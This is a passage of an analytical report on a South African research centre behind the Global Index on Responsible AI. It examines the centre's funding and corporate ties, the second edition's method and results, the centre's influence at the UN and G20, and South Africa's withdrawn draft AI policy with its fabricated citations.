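### Who pays for the work

Canada and Britain pay for the Center's three largest projects, through IDRC and the FCDO. IDRC's *Addressing the global AI challenge* (2025) values the whole AI4D partnership at 110 million Canadian dollars, but that money covers many organisations. The Center's two annual reports contain no accounts, so they don't show how much each funder gave.

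| Source | Work since 2024 | Listed in 2026 as |
|---|---|---|
| IDRC and FCDO | The Index, the Observatory and the African Hub | Funders |
| Gates Foundation | Support for and review of generative AI projects | Funder |
| Luminate, a philanthropic organisation | A report on technology and justice in Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa, with more papers planned | Funder |
| GIZ, Germany's development agency | A network of African and Asian policymakers, and a planned study of enforceable AI laws | Funder |
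| South Africa's science department | No specific project named | Funder |
| Google | Model rules, training materials for regulators, a cloud policy paper and an economics course | Partner |
| Meta | A study of AI in Africa and a report on aligning AI rules across regions | Partner |

The 2025 closure of USAID, the American aid agency, does not seem to have damaged the Center's main projects. USAID is not on the 2026 list of funders, and in the Center's first annual report the founders thank only Canadian and British bodies for supporting the Index. The greater danger is that all three big projects depend on one programme. Britain announced in 2025 that it would cut its aid budget from 0.5 to 0.3 percent of national income by 2027.

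The center doesn't list Google or Meta among its funders, although both commissioned work from it. Its first annual report was clearer about this and put a Meta study under "Other Funded Activities". That study came with three policy briefs, including two on open-source AI, when Meta was promoting its freely available Llama models. In 2025 Meta's public policy team commissioned a second report, on AI rules in Africa, the Middle East and Turkey.

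The Google commission is harder to reconcile with independence. It included a training toolkit and playbook for African data protection authorities, the regulators who decide whether companies such as Google handle personal data lawfully. The materials cover accountability, impact assessments and dispute resolution, and the Center piloted the playbook with South Africa's Information Regulator. Google has an interest in how its regulators are trained, though many regulators could use the help and the materials may well be strict. The Center also plans to hold events with Google on South Africa's AI policy priorities, while it advises the government on that policy.

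The Center's new International Advisory Board adds to the concern. One of its four members, Ololade Shyllon, leads Meta's advocacy on privacy and data protection in Africa, the Middle East and Turkey. Another, Reggie Townsend, is a vice president at the software company SAS. The other two are Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, a philosopher who chairs UNESCO's commission on the ethics of science and technology, and Ayumi Moore Aoki, who founded Women in Tech Global. The board advises the Center, whose three directors are the same as in its first year.

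Adams describes the Center as "rigorous, independent, globally connected". The public money behind its main projects supports the claim of independence, because the Index and the Observatory don't depend on technology companies. But public funders have interests too. The Index scores Britain, Canada and South Africa, whose governments all fund the Center. There is no evidence that any funder changed a finding. Because the Index's scores and country data are published, interference would be easier to detect there than in a commissioned toolkit. For the corporate work, it would help to know how much the companies paid and whether they could ask for changes before publication.

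### Who runs the Center

In January 2026 Adams took up a research professorship at Cambridge University, where she also became executive director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. She stayed at the Center, whose annual report, published a few months later, lists her as chief executive and Adeleke as executive director. Adeleke has also been an assistant professor at Saint Mary's University in Canada since August 2025. The annual report doesn't describe how the two divide their time. The Center has a team of 13, with Leah Junck as head of research.

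## The second Index and the Center's part in UN and national policy, 2026

In July 2026 the Center published the second edition of the Index, which covers 135 countries, 39 of them African. The evidence dates from 1 November 2023 to 30 September 2025, starting where the first edition's evidence ended. The Center's *Open Call*, an advertisement for web developers, had listed the edition as due in May.

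Sources disagree on where the launch took place. The Center's annual report had said it would be on the sidelines of the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, but Financial Nigeria places the release in Cape Town on 8 July, the day after the Dialogue ended. "Cape Town" could be the dateline of a press release, and staff may well have presented the results in Geneva too.

### What the Center changed

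The indicators now fall into five dimensions: AI use in public services, ethics and sustainability, inclusion and diversity, labour and skills, and trust and safety. The pillars are also new. The Center's press release for the launch, *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, lists them as AI policy, civil society engagement and enabling conditions. The AI policy pillar covers laws, regulations and policies, and their implementation.

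The most important change in the second edition is its closer attention to implementation. In the first edition, a health ministry's guideline telling hospitals to assess AI tools before buying them would have earned points mainly for existing. For the second, researchers also looked for signs that someone was carrying out such a guideline, such as an oversight body, a budget, a monitoring system or a programme. This answers much of the complaint that the Index rewarded policies that existed only on paper. But the signs vary a lot in value, since a funded regulator takes years to build and a consultation, which also counts, can be held in an afternoon.

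The Center also dropped the coefficients, so a weak state with a good AI law no longer loses points because of its reputation for corruption.

The spring annual report gives more than 100,000 data points, while the press release gives more than 68,000. The lower figure is better to use because it is newer and refers specifically to what the 135 country researchers collected. The higher one may include reviewers' entries or material that the team later removed. The lower figure works out to about 500 data points per country, far fewer than the 1,862 questions each researcher answered for the first edition. The Center says it streamlined the review process, and it seems to have shortened the questionnaire as well.

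The Center again relied on one researcher in each country, but it could be more selective this time because more than 1,000 people applied to join the research network.

### The results

The world average score was about 35 out of 100. Countries in the Global North averaged 55 and those in the Global South 27. Africa's average of 22 was the lowest of any region. Only six African countries (Nigeria, Egypt, Kenya, Ghana, Benin and Morocco) scored above the world average, and South Africa, where the Center is based, was not one of them.

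| Country | Score | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 74.66 | First in the world |
| Brazil | 63.30 | First in Latin America |
| Japan | 55.66 | First in Asia |
| United States | 53.34 | Second in Northern America |
| Kyrgyzstan | 51.64 | Second in Asia |
| South Korea | 47.69 | Third in Asia |
| Nigeria | 45.93 | First in Africa, 38th in the world |
| New Zealand | 45.81 | Second in Oceania |
| Singapore | 45.21 | Fourth in Asia |
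| China | 43.58 | Fifth in Asia |

Researchers found evidence of implementation for 55 percent of active frameworks worldwide and 45 percent in the Global South. Part of the gap probably exists because Southern governments adopted many of their frameworks only recently. A strategy from mid-2025 had little time to produce a budget or an oversight body before evidence collection ended in September. Poorer governments may also publish fewer records, so researchers may have missed some implementation.

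The weakest indicator covers governments' own use of AI. Only 18 percent of countries, or about 24, require public bodies to disclose the algorithmic systems they use, while 58 percent have some framework on transparency and explainability. People can hardly challenge a decision about their welfare payment if they don't know that software helped to make it. Researchers found credible evidence of government misuse of AI in 35 countries, which must be a minimum because they could only find cases that had become public. Kenya and Ghana, both in Africa's top five, have documented cases of what the Center calls unacceptable-risk AI.

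Seventy-two countries have frameworks on retraining people for an economy with AI, but only 39 have frameworks that protect workers, up from 33 in the first edition. The number of countries with a framework on gender and AI rose much more, from 24 to 55, though researchers found evidence of implementation in only 24 of the 55. The Center found government-funded local-language technology projects in 52 countries, but few governments require developers to use diverse data or adapt their systems to local conditions.

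According to the press release, the implementation rate in Africa was 65.52 percent for frameworks on labour and skills and 20.45 percent for those on ethics and sustainability. The simplest fractions that give these percentages are 19 of 29 and 9 of 44. If those are the real counts, a handful of programmes in a few countries could change either rate by several points. Overall, African governments had a framework covering a topic in 170 cases, and the framework was legally enforceable in 21 percent of them. That is about 36 cases among 39 countries, or slightly less than one per country.

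### Is the Global South catching up?

The Center reports that the number of topics covered by countries' frameworks rose 88 percent in the Global South and 35 percent in the Global North. Both percentages are correct, but they give the misleading impression that the South is catching up.

| | First edition | Second edition | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics covered, Global South | 2.5 | 4.7 | 2.2 (88%) |
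| Topics covered, Global North | 8.2 | 11.1 | 2.9 (35%) |
| Gap | 5.7 | 6.4 | 0.7 |

The South's percentage increase is higher because it started from a lower base. The average northern country added more topics than the average southern one, so the gap grew from 5.7 topics to 6.4. The South did gain in relative terms, since the North covered 3.3 times as many topics in the first edition and 2.4 times as many in the second. That ratio shows which group is growing faster, but the number of missing protections is more relevant to someone in a country with no rule on automated welfare decisions, and by that measure the average southern country is further behind than before.

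The Center also points out that 203 of the 306 new cases, or 66 percent, came from the Global South. The regional averages imply that about 70 percent of the countries in the Index are southern, so the South's share of new cases was slightly lower than its share of countries.

The gap is much wider for binding rules. In the Global South, 78 percent of cases are non-binding, compared with 42 percent in the North. Applying those rates to the averages in the table gives a typical southern country binding rules on about one topic and a typical northern country binding rules on more than six. A person wronged by an algorithm usually can't rely on a non-binding strategy in court, though guidance may be a wise first step for a ministry with no experience of AI.

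### Can the two editions be compared?

The Center changed the Index's dimensions, pillars and treatment of implementation for the second edition, and removed the coefficients, so a country's score could go up or down without any change in its policies. The United States was fifth in the first edition, but at least 20 countries scored higher than it in the second. President Trump revoked the previous administration's main order on AI safety in January 2025, during the period the evidence covers, so some of the drop may reflect a real change in policy, though the published ranks don't show how much.

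Counts of countries and topics are safer to compare, because "does this country have a framework on gender and AI?" means much the same in both editions. But the press release describes the new cases as ones "identified since the 1st Edition", which could include older documents that the first researcher missed, in which case a more thorough search would look like progress. The Center could solve this by publishing the adoption date of every framework and rescoring the first edition's evidence with the new method.

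### Why Kyrgyzstan outscores South Korea

Kyrgyzstan scored four points more than South Korea, six more than Singapore and eight more than China. The Index does not measure how advanced a country is in AI. AKIpress' *Kyrgyzstan ranks 116th in Government AI Readiness Index 2025* (2026) reports that Oxford Insights put Kyrgyzstan in the bottom half of the 195 countries it ranked. That ranking is compatible with the Index scores because it measures how ready a government is to use AI. A headline in Whitehead's *Nigeria Tops Africa on Responsible AI Governance Index* (2026) likewise distinguishes Nigeria's first place in Africa from deploying AI.

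As a small country, Kyrgyzstan could write a modern law quickly. Its president signed a Digital Code with a chapter on AI in the summer of 2025, just in time for the Index, and this probably accounts for a good part of its score. Media Rights Agenda's *Global AI Governance Report Highlights Nigeria’s Progress* attributes Nigeria's recognition to work on AI literacy and children's rights, and cites commitments in the national AI strategy of 2025.

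It is harder to say whether Kyrgyzstan really protects people's rights better than South Korea does. The World Justice Project (2025), which rates the rule of law around the world, recorded declines in Kyrgyzstan in civic participation, civil justice and the courts' ability to limit the executive. The old coefficients would have lowered Kyrgyzstan's score for this. They were crude, and the Index measures AI policy more cleanly without them, but it is now a poorer guide to whether that policy will help anyone. It would be better to print the rule-of-law rating next to the score and let readers weigh the two.

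The four-point gap between Kyrgyzstan and South Korea may also partly reflect differences between the two researchers, one of whom may have searched harder or read a vague clause more generously. The ranking supports the claim that Kyrgyzstan had adopted more AI rules than most people would expect, but little more.

### The UN Dialogue and UN posts

The Center wants the Index to change what governments do, and it describes its staff as shaping national and international policy. To show that the Center changed a policy, you would need a passage or decision that can be traced to it, for example through successive drafts or the word of an official who was involved. Speaking at a meeting, sitting on a panel or appearing in a footnote only gives someone a chance to influence policy.

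The biggest official event of the year was the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, the General Assembly created the Dialogue to follow up on a commitment in the 2024 Global Digital Compact, and it was the first international AI forum to seat all 193 member states with companies, civil society and academics. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries and over 1,000 other organisations. A second session will be held in New York in May 2027.

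In their summary, the co-chairs stress global AI divides, human rights, the protection of children and the need to build capacity. The Center works on these subjects, but so did many of the other organisations, and the UN had committed itself to most of them before the Center existed. The overlap is therefore very little evidence of who influenced whom.

On 8 July, 180 people attended a separate conference at the Palais des Nations in Geneva, according to Global Network Initiative's *Report Launch* (2026). The conveners included the UN Human Rights Office and the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, through which the Center is indirectly linked to the event.

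Advisory posts bring people closer to the drafting. The Center's annual report lists these at the UN:

- Adams advises a programme on AI trust and safety at the UN Development Programme (UNDP).
- Adams and Adeleke belong to an expert group on making different countries' AI rules work together, which the UN's digital technology office convenes.
- Mark Gaffley, a researcher at the Center, joined a roundtable on AI in security and defence run by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. Its members met in Beijing in 2025.

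The annual report lists 16 appointments in the year "to national and regional technical advisory bodies and academic positions". It describes all 16, and half are academic. Five of those eight are honorary lectureships at the University of Cape Town, which grew out of a course the Center runs there. None of the 16 is with a national government. The UN appointments show that officials value the Center's expertise, especially as UNDP and UNIDIR could have chosen from many other experts. The annual report doesn't connect any of the UN appointments to a UN decision or a sentence in a UN document.

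UNESCO has influenced the Center more clearly than the Center has influenced UNESCO. The Center's annual report lists UNESCO as a partner, and the Center based the new Index's indicators partly on UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. The Index also helps UNESCO, because governments that signed the recommendation can now see that someone is checking on them.

### The G20 and the policymaker network

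South Africa held the G20 presidency in 2025. Adams co-chaired a task team on education, science and the digital divide for the W20, the G20's women's engagement group, and contributed to a policy brief. According to the brief, prioritising digital inclusion could add more than $2 trillion to G20 economies. It identifies online violence as a major barrier to women's participation, and recommends mentoring as well as schooling for women, along with better data on gender.

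An engagement group sends recommendations to governments, which are free to ignore them. The Center's account ends with the brief, so tracing the brief's influence would require comparing it with the declarations that ministers and leaders signed, and checking whether any shared wording was already in earlier G20 texts.

The Africa-Asia AI Policymaker Network gives the Center more regular access to officials. It brings together policymakers from Rwanda, South Africa, Ghana, Kenya, Uganda, Indonesia and India, with the HSRC and Germany's aid agency GIZ. The Center was its secretariat in 2025 and kept the role in 2026. A secretariat can have influence because it often prepares the agenda and writes up what people agreed. At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, the network held a closed meeting on infrastructure, regulation and safety, and a discussion document followed.

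The Center may matter most in closed meetings, where officials who are writing their first AI rules can ask each other what worked. Its influence there is also the hardest for outsiders to check, because an official might put an idea from a meeting into a law without naming the source. The Center may therefore have had influence even where no result is visible.

### Citation and use

The annual report says 97 independent sources cited the Center's work in 2025/26. More than 30 publications from over 20 countries referred to the Index, including some from the OECD, UNDP, UNICEF's research office and the governments of Australia and New Zealand. The list also includes Meta, which is hardly an independent source, since it commissions work from the Center.

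These figures show that researchers and officials know the Index and find it convenient. But every citation counts equally toward the total, whether an author lists the Index among similar projects, borrows one number for an introduction or relies on it for a recommendation.

The East-West Management Institute's *Global Index on Responsible AI (GIRAI)* makes the much stronger claim that the first edition "informed AI policy development in countries such as Kenya and Colombia". It adds that UNESCO reports featured the Index and that other global indexes have incorporated it. The claim about Kenya and Colombia is plausible, because officials planning a new policy often look for international comparisons. But the Institute is a partner in the project and has a stake in the Index's success, and "informed" could describe anything from a briefing to a new chapter. The Institute or the Center could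 easily support the claim by quoting the relevant policy passages.

Adams's contribution to the African Union's 2024 strategy is still the best-documented case of influence on an official text, though its extent is unclear.

### South Africa's national AI policy

The Center advises the South African government on AI policy and might expect to have the most influence there. But South Africa had no national AI policy by December 2026, so the Center's influence could not be traced in one.

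The cabinet approved the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) in the spring, and it appeared in the government gazette on 10 April. The public had until 10 June to comment. Then the news site News24 discovered that several academic journals cited in the draft did not exist. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft on 26 April. SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026) quotes Malatsi as saying the failure was "not a mere technical issue" and had damaged the draft's credibility.

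Polity, a South African news site, reports in *South Africa targets January 2027 for revised AI policy after earlier withdrawal* (2026) that Malatsi admitted the use of AI to compile the references had not been disclosed. The department suspended two officials during an investigation and planned a seven-person panel to review the document and replace the false citations. The cabinet approved the withdrawal in June, and ITWeb's *SA’s draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026) gives 12 June as the date of the withdrawal in the gazette.

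The new timetable soon slipped. In May the department expected to send a revised policy to the cabinet by November. Van Rooyen (2026) reports in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* that by late October the drafting team had until the end of November to finish, and the cabinet would receive the policy by March 2027. The public will be able to comment only after that. Whitehead (2026) reports in *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft* that officials told Parliament's communications committee in November that they had no mandate to brief it on the new text. Some members were considering a dedicated AI law instead.

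There is no evidence that the Center wrote any part of the withdrawn draft, had anything to do with its references, or shaped the policy's contents through its advice. The redraft will offer a fairer test of the Center's influence than most of its other work, because the two versions can be compared. If the new version required public bodies to disclose their algorithms, for instance, it would match one of the Index's main recommendations. Public submissions and the panel's records might then show whether the idea came from the Center.
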